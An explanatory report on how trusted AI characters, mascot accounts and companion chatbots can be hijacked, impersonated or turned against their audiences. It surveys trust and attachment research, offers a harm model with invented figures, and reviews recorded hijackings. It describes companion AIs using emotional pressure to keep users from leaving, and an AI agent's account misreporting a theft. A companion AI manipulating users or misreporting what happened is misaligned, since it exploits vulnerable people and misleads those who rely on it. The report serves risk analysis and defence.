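# Persona trust capital: trusted AI characters as an attack surface

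## What trust capital is and who can misuse it

Persona trust capital is an audience's willingness to believe, obey, confide in and forgive a character without checking. It grows over weeks or years as people get to know the character, which may be a brand's mascot on social media, a chatbot that plays a figure from a novel, or an AI companion that talks with the same person every evening. People trust a name, a voice and a face, but they seldom know who writes the words. Someone who gains control of the character can therefore gain the trust too, at least until the audience notices.

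If a message asks people to log in on an unfamiliar website to claim a gift, they may be more likely to click, and less likely to check the address first, when it comes from a character they have liked for years than when it comes from an unknown account. *Social Phishing* (2007) reports an early measurement of a similar gap, with human friends instead of characters. In 2005, researchers emailed students at Indiana University a link to a site that asked for their university password but whose address visibly did not belong to the university. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% of the students entered a valid password, compared with 16% when it seemed to come from a stranger with a university address.

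Friendship differs from fondness for a puppet, though, and people can comply with a sender they aren't fond of. The researchers compare their result with a study at the West Point military academy, where 80% of 400 cadets followed a link from a fictitious colonel. Clicking a link is a smaller step than giving up a password, as the students did, but the colonel's rank alone was enough to get the cadets to click.

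### The vocabulary

A persona is the stable name, voice, look and manner through which an AI system or an account addresses people. The word comes from research on broadcasting, where it means a media character, as Schramm explains in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes a recent example, an AI agent called Liv that Borges built and put into his WhatsApp and Signal groups for two months. Liv had a picture, a phone number and a sense of humour modelled on his. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photograph of her baby.

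Borges and Gill trace this effect to six design choices: the name, the picture, a place in the user's contacts, the source of the personality, membership of shared chats, and persistence across conversations. They argue that the same language model can feel like a tool in one interface and like somebody in another. Their evidence is one builder's diary and twelve interviews, with no controlled experiment. But if they are right, an operator can replace the model and keep the persona.

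Conversation logs give some idea of what trust capital looks like in practice. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, coded 114 chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. In 35 of the chats, users confided in the AI about their private lives, often over many turns. In 22, they treated its personal advice as credible, which the researchers call "parasocial trust". In 13, they went further and came close to obeying it, letting it decide emotional questions, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship problem. None of the 14 behaviours the researchers coded amounts to forgiving the AI, and the logs cannot show whether users checked the advice elsewhere.

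Trust of this kind seems to be very uneven in the same data. Five chats accounted for about 61% of all the turns in which the coders found any of the 14 behaviours. The donors were volunteers, so the exact share may differ among other users. Still, someone who took control of such a character might gain great influence over a few people and little over the rest.

"Persona trust capital" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Marketing writers apply the term "trust capital" to firms. Branding Strategy Insider's *The Trust Power Strategy Behind Leading Brands* describes it as an intangible asset that helps a brand weather a crisis. Dupont and Karpoff, in *A theory of social capital and trust*, find little coherence in how earlier research defines the related terms "social capital" and "trust". Persona trust capital has no standard unit. The word "capital" is also misleading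 in one respect, because an operator can own a persona's account and software but not the trust, which the audience can withdraw.

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a figure who does not know of or cannot reciprocate the person's feelings. The idea goes back to 1956, when the Chicago sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl observed that television viewers formed ties with on-screen personalities that resembled their ties with family and friends. For example, a viewer may feel that she knows a talk-show host and defend him in an argument, though he has never heard of her. Horton and Wohl distinguished the parasocial interaction, which happens during the programme, from the relationship, which lasts between programmes. The lasting relationship is what someone else can later exploit.

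Sources disagree about whether the word "parasocial" fits chatbots. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025), now covers bonds with an artificial intelligence. But a television host cannot hear the viewer, while AI agents can "talk back", as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) puts it. For this reason, Liu's *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?* warns against applying the concept uncritically. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) replies in effect that the two-way exchange is an illusion and the underlying asymmetry remains.

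The definition above fits both cases if, as is usually assumed, a language model has no feelings to return. But the objection matters for misuse, because someone who takes over a chatbot can have it answer each user's doubts in the voice that user already likes, while someone who took over a television host's programme could only broadcast. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, also suggests that adaptive replies may make the bond more powerful than the earlier, one-way kind.

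Attachment is an emotional bond that shows when people seek the character out, rely on it and feel distress at its loss. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, takes four markers of it from developmental psychology:

- People try to stay close to the figure. Some Replika users keep the app open while they work.
- They suffer when it goes away.
- They turn to it for comfort when upset, which psychologists call a safe haven.
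- They draw enough security from it to explore and act on their own, which psychologists call a secure base.

De Freitas finds all four among users of AI companions, though he calls the evidence for the secure base the most tentative. In one survey he reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users placed it below every human relationship.

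Attachment and trust capital often grow together, but either can exist without the other. A customer may believe everything a bank's chatbot tells her about fees and feel nothing when the bank retires it, while a fan may adore a puppet but never take its advice on money. A measure that weakens attachment may therefore leave trust capital intact, and finding out whether it does requires evidence.

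Trust transfer occurs when trust in a known source extends to something new that is linked with it. In *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction of Hypertext Links*, Stewart and Zhang (2002) had people shop for a laptop and visit two sites: a computing magazine's, which they tended to trust, and an unknown seller's. In a pretest with 114 people, a link between the sites made participants think the two organisations had more dealings with each other, and those who thought so trusted the seller somewhat more.

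Trust can transfer from a character to something else, or to a character from something else. A persona that users love can lead them to trust an unknown product or website by recommending it. A new chatbot can also gain users' trust by taking the name of a hero they have known since childhood, even though its operator did nothing to earn that trust.

### Three kinds of character

A mascot account is a social media account that speaks as a brand's or programme's character. A character chatbot is a conversational AI that plays a named figure, fictional or real, for many users. A companion AI is a conversational AI that people use for an ongoing personal relationship, and it usually remembers them. The table shows the typical case of each.

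| | Mascot account | Character chatbot | Companion AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the words | Usually staff | A language model, under instructions from the company or the character's creator | A language model, under the company's instructions and the user's own settings |
| People reached at once | Every follower, with one post | Many users in separate chats | One user per relationship, but all users through a company-wide update |
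| Public or private | Public | Mostly private | Private |
| What it remembers | Little about any one follower | Mainly the current chat | Personal facts and past conversations |
| Who would notice a change | Any reader | Regular users, if they compare notes | Often only the user |

The last two columns are hard to separate in practice. Character.AI, which has 28 million active users by De Freitas's figures, hosts both kinds of use. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 155 donated transcripts from Character.AI and Replika, set aside 41 as pure storytelling, and treated the rest as genuine conversation with a companion.

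Legislators define companion chatbots differently. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* defines them as chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. A character chatbot that someone returns to every night could fit that definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York's law also refers to a chatbot's ability to keep a user's history and start conversations unprompted.

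Memory varies as much within a kind as between kinds. Nguyen and colleagues found that, among the 63 donors whose chat histories had usable dates, the histories spanned a mean of 92 days and a median of a tenth of a day. At least half of these histories therefore covered no more than a few hours, while others were long enough to be worth an intruder's search.

Mascot accounts are mostly not AI, but they belong in the comparison because they provide the clearest recorded hijackings of a loved persona, such as the 2025 hijacking of the X account of Elmo, the *Sesame Street* puppet. The posts are public, so followers take screenshots, reporters call, and the owner has to explain what happened. If a hijacked companion AI started pushing its user towards a bad decision, it would do so in a private chat, and the user might think the character was just in a mood. A shortage of recorded companion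 hijackings is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

Quick discovery also offers only limited protection. In the Indiana experiment, 70% of the successful logins came within the first 12 hours. If a mascot's followers respond at a similar speed, staff who recover the account the next morning may be too late to protect most of the people who would obey.

### What an outsider or owner can take over

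A persona rests on several things, and different people may control each of them.

- Whoever holds the login to the account can post as the character to everyone who follows it.
- Whoever edits the instructions to the model, the written text that tells it which character to play and how, can change the character's behaviour in every chat that uses them.
- Whoever controls the model itself can retrain or replace it while the name and the face stay the same.
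- Whoever reaches the stored memories can learn what users have confided or alter what the character appears to know about them.
- Whoever copies the name and likeness can address the audience without entering the operator's systems at all.
- Whoever buys the company, a Character.AI for instance, can acquire all of these in one transaction.

Users tend to pay too little attention to the memories. In the group chats that Borges and Gill describe, the photograph of the baby went into a memory store that belonged to Borges, one of the group's members. The mother had not set up this store and could not inspect it. She saw her relationship with Liv as a matter between friends, but an intruder could have exploited it by reading the store, without ever writing a word in Liv's voice.

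### Hijackers, impostors and rightful owners

Compromise means control of a persona by someone its audience did not agree to trust. The simplest example is a hacker who has a mascot's password. An employee who secretly rewrites a chatbot's instructions for private ends also compromises the persona, despite having a valid login. In both cases, the rightful operator is a victim along with the audience and has good reason to end the compromise.

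In impersonation, an impostor copies a persona's name and manner into a new account or chatbot and leaves the real persona untouched. People easily confuse this with compromise. The researchers in Indiana had only forged the sender's name on their emails, yet many students were convinced that the researchers had broken into email accounts. Some students may have changed their passwords, which does nothing to stop forgery.

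In operator manipulation, the company that legitimately runs the persona uses its trust capital against its own users. De Freitas reports an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when people tried to leave. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such tactics significantly increased engagement in a general-population sample. De Freitas attributes this to the user's urge to look after someone in need. The simulated distress draws on that urge, so that leaving means abandoning a dependant as well as giving up a comfort. Companion apps usually earn money from engagement, so the company best placed to detect the manipulation also profits from it.

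Change of control is the broadest of these terms. It covers any event, lawful or not, that puts different people or a different model behind the same persona. Examples include a hijacking, a merger, a new team of writers and a routine model update, though in the last three there may be no offender to pursue. The new people may treat the audience better than the old ones did. They may also inherit years of confidences and later start to use them, which turns a lawful change of control into operator manipulation even though the same people still run the character.

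It is often hard to say what an audience agreed to. Borges and Gill argue that people who accept an AI agent's presence in a group chat have not consented to its processing of their messages, and that existing consent frameworks conflate the two. A similar problem arises when a persona is sold. The users of a companion AI may have accepted terms that allow a sale without ever considering whether they would tell the buyer what they told the character.

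## What theory predicts about trust and the size of the harm

Theories of trust and attachment suggest that a request from a hijacked character does more harm than the same request from an unknown account, although most of these theories are older than companion AIs. They don't establish how large the difference is, and they support opposite predictions about how quickly people notice a takeover.

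### How trust turns into harm

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This willingness exposes people to harm only when they act on it. In the model, a person compares their trust in the other party with the risk they see in the situation, and takes the risk if the trust is greater. Monitoring the other party is a sign that the person is not taking the risk.

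A hijacker can choose requests that look harmless. A user who would refuse to send $700 to an unfamiliar account might still tell her companion which bank she uses.

People can also trust without deliberating. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust in which people stop asking whether something is reliable. A climber who trusts her rope in this way doesn't think about whether it is sound. On this account, a user can insist that her AI companion is only software, expect no goodwill from it, and still have stopped checking what it tells her. Nguyen points out that a climber with an old rope needs to know whether that particular rope is still sound. Users likewise need to ask whether a persona is still reliable after control of it changes, but those who trust it in this way are no longer in the habit of asking.

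The persona's good record makes this worse. Mayer and colleagues expect each good outcome to improve people's view of the party they trusted, and each bad one to damage it. That works well as long as the trusted party stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the minimal risk in trusting as the chance that the trusted party fails to do what one depends on it for. In a hijacking, the old operator may still be reliable but no longer be the one speaking, so users can't judge the intruder by their years of good experience.

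Trust also leads people to disclose more. In a later paper, Mayer and Davis list sharing sensitive information as a possible outcome of trust, along with letting the other party control things that matter. A quick recovery limits the harm from compliance, because people comply with a hijacker only after the hijacker arrives. But it can't undo earlier disclosures, which are already stored when the break-in happens. In the donated companion chats that Nguyen and colleagues coded, users who confided in the AI did so about 17 times per chat on average. An intruder could read such a history in minutes and then use it to make later requests more convincing.

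It is less clear how far trust carries over from one kind of request to another. Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?". A user may rely on a companion for comfort but dismiss its investment tips. Mayer and colleagues base trust on ability, integrity and benevolence, which is the belief that the other party wants to do good for the person trusting them, apart from any profit. Only ability is specific to a task. A belief in benevolence could plausibly carry over from comfort to money, and they expect its influence to grow as a relationship develops. They also warn that their model concerns organisations and may not hold elsewhere.

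### What attachment adds

Attachment theory began with infants and their caregivers. In *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, Khan and Blagrove (2026) explain the attachment system that the psychologist John Bowlby described. A child keeps track of whether a protective figure is available and seeks closeness when a threat or separation makes it feel unsafe. Tiredness, illness and pain can also trigger the system. If companion AIs engage this system in adults, their influence should be strongest when users are exhausted or alone, and a hijacker who kept control for weeks would reach many people at such moments.

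De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects because they combine features that other targets of attachment offer only in part. They reply, seem to understand, rarely judge and are always available. He predicts that if experimenters strengthen people's attachment to a companion, for instance through personalisation or repeated conversation, its displays of distress will keep them in the app more effectively. Testing this would come close to measuring the harm that trust adds, though staying in a chat harms a user much less than sending money.

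People who choose companions may also differ from those who follow a mascot. Kaffee and colleagues note that constant, non-judgmental availability appeals to anxiously attached people, who worry about losing those they depend on. A companion's threat to withdraw might affect them more than most people. So if companion users complied more than mascot followers, the difference could reflect the kind of people they are as well as the strength of their bond.

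None of this explains why someone who seeks comfort from a character would also believe what it says. Developmental psychology offers one possible explanation. *Epistemic Trust and the Emergence of Conduct Problems* describes a proposal by Talia and colleagues that infants who seek little closeness to a caregiver under stress may also be less interested in information of any kind from that caregiver. If so, seeking comfort from someone and believing them would be linked from infancy. But this proposal is about infants and caregivers, so it is only weak support for a similar link in adults who use chatbots.

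In the donated chats, affection was much more common than obedience. Users treated the AI as a genuine companion, with experiences of its own, in 58 chats and came close to obeying it in 13. Counting the people who feel close to a character would therefore probably greatly overestimate how many would obey it. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of harm from the relationship in about a tenth of the chats, most often negative emotions such as anger and distress.

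Khan and Blagrove doubt that many of these ties are attachments. They would use the word only when researchers have shown that a person uses the figure as a safe haven and a secure base. Other close ties may be "affective social bonds", in which one particular partner regulates a person's emotions and bodily state. Khan and Blagrove also reject placing ties on a single scale from weak to strong, because seeking security, preferring one partner and being calmed by that partner depend on separate mechanisms. If they are right, a designer who wants to "halve attachment" has to say which of these to reduce, and may reduce one that has little to do with compliance.

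They also find in their review that research on robots often measures trust and calls it bonding. If such a study found that strongly bonded users comply more, it would have shown only that trusting users comply more.

### Whether attached people notice sooner or later

Trust can delay detection because people make excuses for those they trust. Sandra Robinson, a management scholar, compared employees' trust in their employer at hiring with whether they thought, 18 months later, that it had broken its obligations. Those who had trusted it more were less likely to see a breach, and when they did see one, they lost less trust. The first result may only mean that trusted employers behaved better, but the second looks more like forgiveness.

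Companion users make similar allowances. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts on how relationships with AI companions ended or changed. Many users distinguished the companion from the platform that ran it. When the companion began to act strangely, they often blamed the company and described the character as intact but restricted. They then tried to repair it, sometimes repeatedly. A user who thinks this way might also excuse a hijacker's messages and keep talking.

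But those users had noticed that something was wrong. Some told their own companion apart from the standard model underneath and complained when the chatbot slipped out of character. This supports the opposite prediction, that people who know a character well will recognise an impostor first, because they have many more past messages to compare a strange one with than a newcomer does. The Reddit posts can't show which effect is stronger, because people who noticed nothing had no reason to post.

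Both predictions may hold for different attacks. According to social judgment theory, people tend to see a small departure from what they expect as consistent with it, but notice a large one. Devoted followers would then quickly catch a crude imitator but take longer to catch a careful one. For example, a mascot that started swearing would alarm them at once, but one that announced a slightly unusual giveaway might not.

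Detection also depends on who can act on a suspicion. On a public account, one devoted fan who reports a false post may protect a large audience, even if most fans make excuses for it. If each reader independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of recognising and reporting the post, the chance that at least one of 1,000 readers does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 10,000 readers, at least one report is almost certain. In private chats, a suspicious user protects only herself unless she tells the operator and the operator acts. Staff who receive angry messages after every routine update may miss the ones that point to an intruder.

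### A simple model of the harm

A rough estimate of the harm multiplies four factors:

Expected yearly harm = chance of compromise × people reached before it is stopped × share who comply × loss per person

The first factor is the probability that someone takes over the persona in a given year. The other three give the harm from one takeover. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Mascot account | Companion AI |
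|---|---|---|
| Audience | 5,000,000 followers | 50,000 users |
| Reached before it is stopped | 10%, or 500,000 people | 60%, or 30,000 people |
| Share of those who comply | 0.02%, or 100 people | 5%, or 1,500 people |
| Loss per person | $700 | $700 |
| Harm per event | $70,000 | $1,050,000 |

The companion causes 15 times as much harm as the mascot with a hundredth of the audience. This result follows from the inputs, mainly a compliance rate 250 times as high as the mascot's, so it is not evidence that companions are more dangerous.

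Measurements of fraud give a rough check on the mascot's figures. *Give and Take* (Liu, Kappos and colleagues, 2024) traced cryptocurrency payments to fake giveaways advertised on YouTube livestreams. About 0.0039% of views produced a victim, roughly a fifth of the invented 0.02%. However, one person can account for several views, and these scams typically used business figures such as Elon Musk, so the rate for a beloved puppet could be quite different. The 638 payments averaged about $3,000, but 20 of them made up half the total value, and the smallest 491 averaged about $390. An average loss of $700 could likewise come from many small losses and a few ruinous ones.

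Attachment could change every factor in the model. It should raise the share who comply if it makes people check less, and it could raise the loss per person if they also hand over larger sums or more damaging secrets. Its effect on reach is uncertain. Attached users open the app more often, so a hijacker's message reaches more of them in the same time, but they could also shorten the attack by noticing something is wrong or prolong it by excusing the character's odd behavior. The chance of compromise should rise if criminals pick the most profitable targets, but an operator with a much-loved character also has more reason to guard it.

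### When weaker attachment would be worth its cost

If a less engaging design halved compliance among the companion's users, from 5% to 2.5%, each event would cost $525,000 less. Halving reach, from 60% to 30%, would save the same amount.

At a 2% yearly chance of compromise, either change saves an expected $10,500 a year, or $0.21 per user (0.02 × 0.6 × 0.025 × $700). If the operator itself exploited its users every year, the chance would be 100% and halving compliance would save $10.50 per user. The saving per user doesn't depend on the number of users, so a companion with 50 million users would face the same trade-off unless its size attracted more attacks.

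On these numbers, protection against hackers is a poor reason to make a companion colder. A user who would pay more than 21 cents a year to keep the companion as it is would be worse off after the change. The case for making it colder is much stronger when the operator exploits its own users, because that harm recurs every year.

An operator that fears hackers can try to reduce reach by detecting intrusions faster, without changing users' relationship with the character. Once it has halved reach, halving compliance as well saves only another $262,500 per event, or about 10 cents per user a year. If the operator itself is manipulative, faster detection by the company is useless because the company already knows about the abuse. Someone outside the company has to find and stop it, and until then weaker attachment may be one of the few protections users have.

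The saving also depends on which prediction about detection is right. If less attached users were slower to notice, reach might rise from 60% to 90% while compliance halved. An event would then cost $787,500, and the saving would be half as large. If reach doubled, which is possible when it starts at 50% or less, the saving would disappear. But a less profitable audience might deter some attackers. If the yearly chance of compromise fell from 2% to 1% and compliance halved, the saving would rise from 21 cents to about 32 cents per user.

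### What the model leaves out

The factors are not independent, as the model of Mayer and colleagues implies. A hijacker who asks for more money makes the request look riskier, so fewer people comply. The people most likely to comply may also be those who would lose most. Suppose that 90% of users are casual, with a 1% chance of complying and a potential loss of $200, while the other 10% are devoted, with a 41% chance and a potential loss of $5,200. The averages are still 5% and $700, which multiply to an expected loss of $35 for each person reached. The actual expected loss is $215, of which about $213 comes from the devoted users. A design that reduced trust only among the casual users would therefore prevent at most about $2 of it.

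Some harms are hard to measure in money. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists emotional dependence, reinforcement of harmful beliefs and reported cases of self-harm among the concerns about AI companions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) uses the phrase "companionship attack vector" for the way a companion could exploit loneliness and other emotional vulnerabilities. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a hypothetical extortionist who copies someone's companion, subjects the copies to simulated torture and uses the evidence as leverage. Here attachment does more than make the user compliant, because the threat depends on the user caring about the companion.

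The benefits of attachment are just as hard to price. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily eased loneliness, and he argues that attachment itself can be good for people. The 21 cents in the example therefore has to be compared with a loss of comfort that nobody has valued in dollars.

### Claims to test

Theory leaves four claims for the evidence to settle:

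- More attachment leads to more compliance. Mayer and colleagues recommend measuring what people do, because a willingness to take a risk is different from taking it. A fair test would have the same character make the same request to people whose attachment differs. Whether compliance rises steadily with attachment is a further question for trials.
- More attachment leads to more disclosure. A comparison of attached and unattached users can't establish this alone, since people with a lot to confide may be the ones who seek out a companion.
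- More attachment makes detection slower, or faster. Tests would need both subtle and obvious changes to a character, and would have to record when people notice, whom they blame and whether they tell anyone.
- More attachment attracts more attacks. Successful hijackings are a poor measure of this, because a well-guarded persona may suffer many attempts and few losses. Researchers would also have to separate the strength of an audience's attachment from its size, since a large following is attractive to criminals even if nobody in it cares much about the character.

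## Hijacked mascot and AI agent accounts

Data from recorded hijackings can replace some of the invented numbers in the model, such as how long an attack lasts and how much money attackers steal. The data are weaker evidence of the effect of affection, because the accounts people love also tend to be large, verified and famous.

### Elmo

On 13 July 2025, someone took over Elmo's X account and posted about half a dozen messages. Some called for violence against Jews, while others insulted President Trump in obscene terms and demanded the release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The account had about 650,000 followers, according to WTOP's *Sesame Workshop regains control of Elmo’s hacked X account after racist posts* (2025). It had recently become a place where people talked about mental health. A year earlier, Elmo had asked how everybody was doing, and President Biden was among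 those who replied.

In many of the posts, the hijacker imitated Elmo's habit of speaking about himself in the third person (Morris, 2025, *Hackers take over Elmo’s X account, post antisemitic rants*), but the language was otherwise nothing like his. Social judgment theory would predict that followers quickly notice such a crude imitation.

The posts stayed up for less than half an hour, according to Howe's *Elmo Hacked*, and the account also appears to have replied to users before its owner recovered it. Morris reports that Sesame Workshop, the nonprofit behind the character, had control again by Monday morning, but Axios' *Elmo hack marks latest antisemitic incident on X* (2025) describes access as still incomplete that day. WKBW's *Elmo's X account posts racist and antisemitic messages after getting hacked* reported that the offensive posts were gone by then, but the profile still linked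 to the Telegram channel of a user who took credit for the hack.

In a statement on Elmo's account on Tuesday, Sesame Workshop blamed the hack on an outside party who had got in "in spite of the security measures in place", according to CBS News' *Elmo's X account hacked, shares antisemitic posts*. Sesame Workshop condemned the posts and said that nobody at the organisation was involved.

The posts kept circulating after they were deleted. A CNN story on CTV News noted that screenshots spread widely, and Howe reproduced the messages from an online archive. It is unknown how many people saw these copies, but most of them probably saw the posts in news about the hack and had no reason to think Elmo's usual writers had written them. A fake giveaway is much less useful to a thief when the screenshot's caption says the account was hacked, but a threat can still frighten the people it targets.

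Nobody seems to have lost money. The hijacker apparently didn't ask for payments or passwords, so the case doesn't show how many people would comply with such a request. The harm was that hundreds of thousands of people could have received racist abuse from the account of a puppet that toddlers learn from, and that Sesame Workshop had to answer for it.

### Grimace and Clippy

On 21 August 2024, hijackers seeking money used McDonald's Instagram account, which had around 5 million followers, to promote a cryptocurrency named after Grimace, the chain's purple mascot. They also posted from the personal Twitter account of Guillaume Huin, a senior marketing director, promising that McDonald's would follow people who held the token and shared their Instagram names, as AOL's *McDonald's targeted by grimace memecoin promoters* reports.

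The token was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke or a character that usually has no other use. Its market value rose to about $20 million and then fell below $1 million. Market value is the latest price multiplied by all the tokens in existence, including unsold ones, so buyers had not put in $20 million. Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses blockchain data, found that the hijacker had controlled about 75% of the tokens just before the posts appeared. When the price rose, the hijacker sold and the price collapsed.

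The hijackers first claimed the $700,000 in proceeds themselves, editing the account's biography to boast about it. SiliconANGLE's *McDonald’s Instagram hacked to promote cryptocurrency scam featuring Grimace* (2024), published the same day, relied on that boast. Later evidence supports the figure. In *ZachXBT's latest investigation* (2024), ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces cryptocurrency payments through public transaction records, followed more than $690,000 from the scheme into two wallets.

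The total doesn't show how many people complied. A loss of $690,000 could mean 2,000 buyers who lost $345 each or 69 who lost $10,000 each. Some buyers may have felt no trust and bet that they could sell to someone more trusting before the price fell.

The first posts appeared late in the morning, and McDonald's had its account back by evening. The company called the hijacking an "isolated incident" and apologised to fans for any offensive language. In its published statement, it didn't mention the people who had bought the token.

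At the start of October 2026, hijackers similarly used Microsoft's official X account to promote a token named after Clippy, the animated paperclip that once offered help in Microsoft Office (Endicott, 2026, *Clippy is back in the news for a very strange reason*). Microsoft confirmed the intrusion, deleted the posts and began an investigation, according to Sina's *微软官方X账号被劫持，黑客借Clippy推广加密货币* (2026).

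*微软官方X账号遭劫持，虚假发布Clippy回归消息* (2026), a short item on another Chinese site, DoNews, adds that the hijackers made Clippy the profile picture for about 30 minutes and promised to bring him back if a post got 500,000 likes. An AI model wrote the item, so these details may be wrong. If they are right, the hijackers began by asking for likes, which took followers little effort and spread the post to more people.

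### AI agents and the people behind them

Some AI agents have their own followings, especially among cryptocurrency traders. One is aixbt, which posts market commentary on X. On 18 March 2025, it lost about 55 ether, then worth around $100,000, as The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported. The ether came from a wallet the agent used for model portfolios.

Accounts of how this happened conflict. The developer, who goes by rxbt, said that an intruder had accessed the agent's dashboard and that nobody had tricked the AI. But the agent's account posted that it "got baited" into sending the money, and at one point put the loss at only 30 ether, according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. Followers who relied on the character's explanation would have got the amount wrong, and perhaps the cause too. A human victim can also be mistaken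 about a break-in, but a language model can produce a fluent explanation without any record of what happened.

The thief took the agent's money rather than its followers', but holders of the aixbt token lost money indirectly because its price fell by over 21% that day. Trust in the persona hardly mattered to the theft. It might have mattered much more if the intruder had made aixbt recommend a worthless token to people who followed its advice.

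Andy Ayrey created Truth Terminal, an AI agent with a strange sense of humour whose posts on X helped make a memecoin called GOAT popular. From 29 October 2024, hijackers controlled Ayrey's own X account, not the agent's, for several days and promoted six memecoins, which brought in $2.178 million by ZachXBT's count. If followers bought because they connected Ayrey with Truth Terminal, they had extended their trust in the AI to its maker, and then to tokens that neither had endorsed.

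Truth Terminal's audience read its posts carefully. About a week earlier, the agent had made a typing error that looked human, and some traders suspected that a person was writing its posts. The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that they sold GOAT, which fell by nearly 60% and lost more than $150 million in market value. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads Twitter, and the price partly recovered.

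This is some evidence that people who know a character well notice small changes in it. It also shows how costly a false alarm can be. But these followers had money at stake, so they had more reason than most mascot fans to look for signs of a human. Knowing Truth Terminal's style also may not have helped them much in the later hijacking, because the false posts came from a different account, in a human's name.

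In early 2026, a name change exposed another popular AI agent to impersonation. Peter Steinberger renamed his assistant Clawdbot to Moltbot after the AI company Anthropic objected to the original name. Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot’s rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026) describes how the old account names on GitHub and X briefly became available during the switch, and impersonators followed. The software itself was clean, but users who looked for it under its old name could have reached a stranger's account instead.

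A single flaw can also expose many agents at once. 404 Media reported that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left open a database that would have let anyone post as any agent on the site. The security company Wiz found that a key in the website's code gave access to around 1.5 million bots, according to Fortune (2026). This was an exposure rather than a recorded theft.

Wiz also estimated that roughly 17,000 people controlled these bots, about 88 each. It found that Moltbook couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, as Fortune (2026) had reported a day earlier. Followers of such an agent would have had trouble telling who controlled it even before anyone broke in.

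An actual intrusion at Doublespeed, an advertising startup, had a similar reach. The company runs at least hundreds of AI-generated social media accounts from a large bank of phones. Schneier reports in *AI Advertising Company Hacked* that a hacker gained control of more than 1,000 of the phones, reported the flaw to the company on 31 October, and said he still had access when the story came out. The intrusion also revealed that the accounts often promoted products without disclosing that the posts were advertisements. The company had therefore exposed the accounts' audiences to operator manipulation before the hacker gained access.

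### Authority without a mascot

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has authority as a financial regulator but no lovable character. On 9 January 2024, an intruder took over the phone number linked to the agency's X account and used it to reset the password. At 4:11 pm, the account falsely announced that the SEC had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin, a decision the market was eagerly awaiting.

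Staff posted a warning from the chair's account at 4:26 pm and another from the hijacked account at 4:42 pm. They believe the intruder lost access between 4:40 and 5:30 pm, according to the SEC's (2024) timeline.

Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 in those 15 minutes before the first warning, then fell by more than $2,000 after the correction, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*. There were about 19.6 million bitcoins at the time, so a rise of $1,000 added nearly $20 billion to their value on paper, or about a thousand times the peak value of the Grimace token. That figure doesn't measure losses, because most owners didn't trade in those minutes, but it does show how much a false post can move a market even when nobody is fond of the account.

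The SEC's post was also more plausible than most scams. Traders already expected an approval, and the real one came the next day.

The hijacking of an individual expert's account offers a closer comparison with Grimace. In September 2023, a hacker took over the X account of Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, and offered followers a free digital collectible. Fortune (2023) reported that, by ZachXBT's count, people who followed the link and connected their wallets lost about $690,000. That is almost as much as ZachXBT traced from the McDonald's hijacking, though no mascot was involved. Affection may still have played a part, since Buterin has admirers.

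The case with the largest combined audience had one of the smallest losses. On 15 July 2020, attackers compromised 130 Twitter accounts, including those of Barack Obama, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and used 45 of the 130 to promote a Bitcoin scam. The scam collected close to $110,000 in 320 payments (Rahalkar, 2023, *A Diamond Model Analysis on Twitter's Biggest Hack*), an average of about $344 per payment.

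| Hijacked account | Basis of its influence | Duration | Money taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmo, July 2025 | A loved puppet | Posts up for under 30 minutes | None reported |
| McDonald's, August 2024 | A large brand and its mascot | Less than a day | About $690,000 |
| Andy Ayrey, October 2024 | The maker of a popular AI agent | Several days | About $2.2 million |
| aixbt's dashboard, March 2025 | An AI market commentator | Unclear | About $100,000, from the agent's own wallet |
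| SEC, January 2024 | An official regulator | 15 minutes to the first warning | No total, but a large movement in bitcoin's price |
| Vitalik Buterin, September 2023 | A technical expert | Unclear | About $690,000 |
| 45 Twitter accounts, July 2020 | Famous people and companies | About two hours | About $110,000 |

### What affection added

The losses don't rise consistently with affection, but the cases also differ in almost every other way. The hijackers of Ayrey's account took about three times as much as the McDonald's hijackers, but they had several days and sold six tokens. They averaged about $363,000 per token, roughly half of what the Grimace token brought in. But McDonald's had millions of followers, and a fast-food brand's followers may include few people who know how to buy a memecoin.

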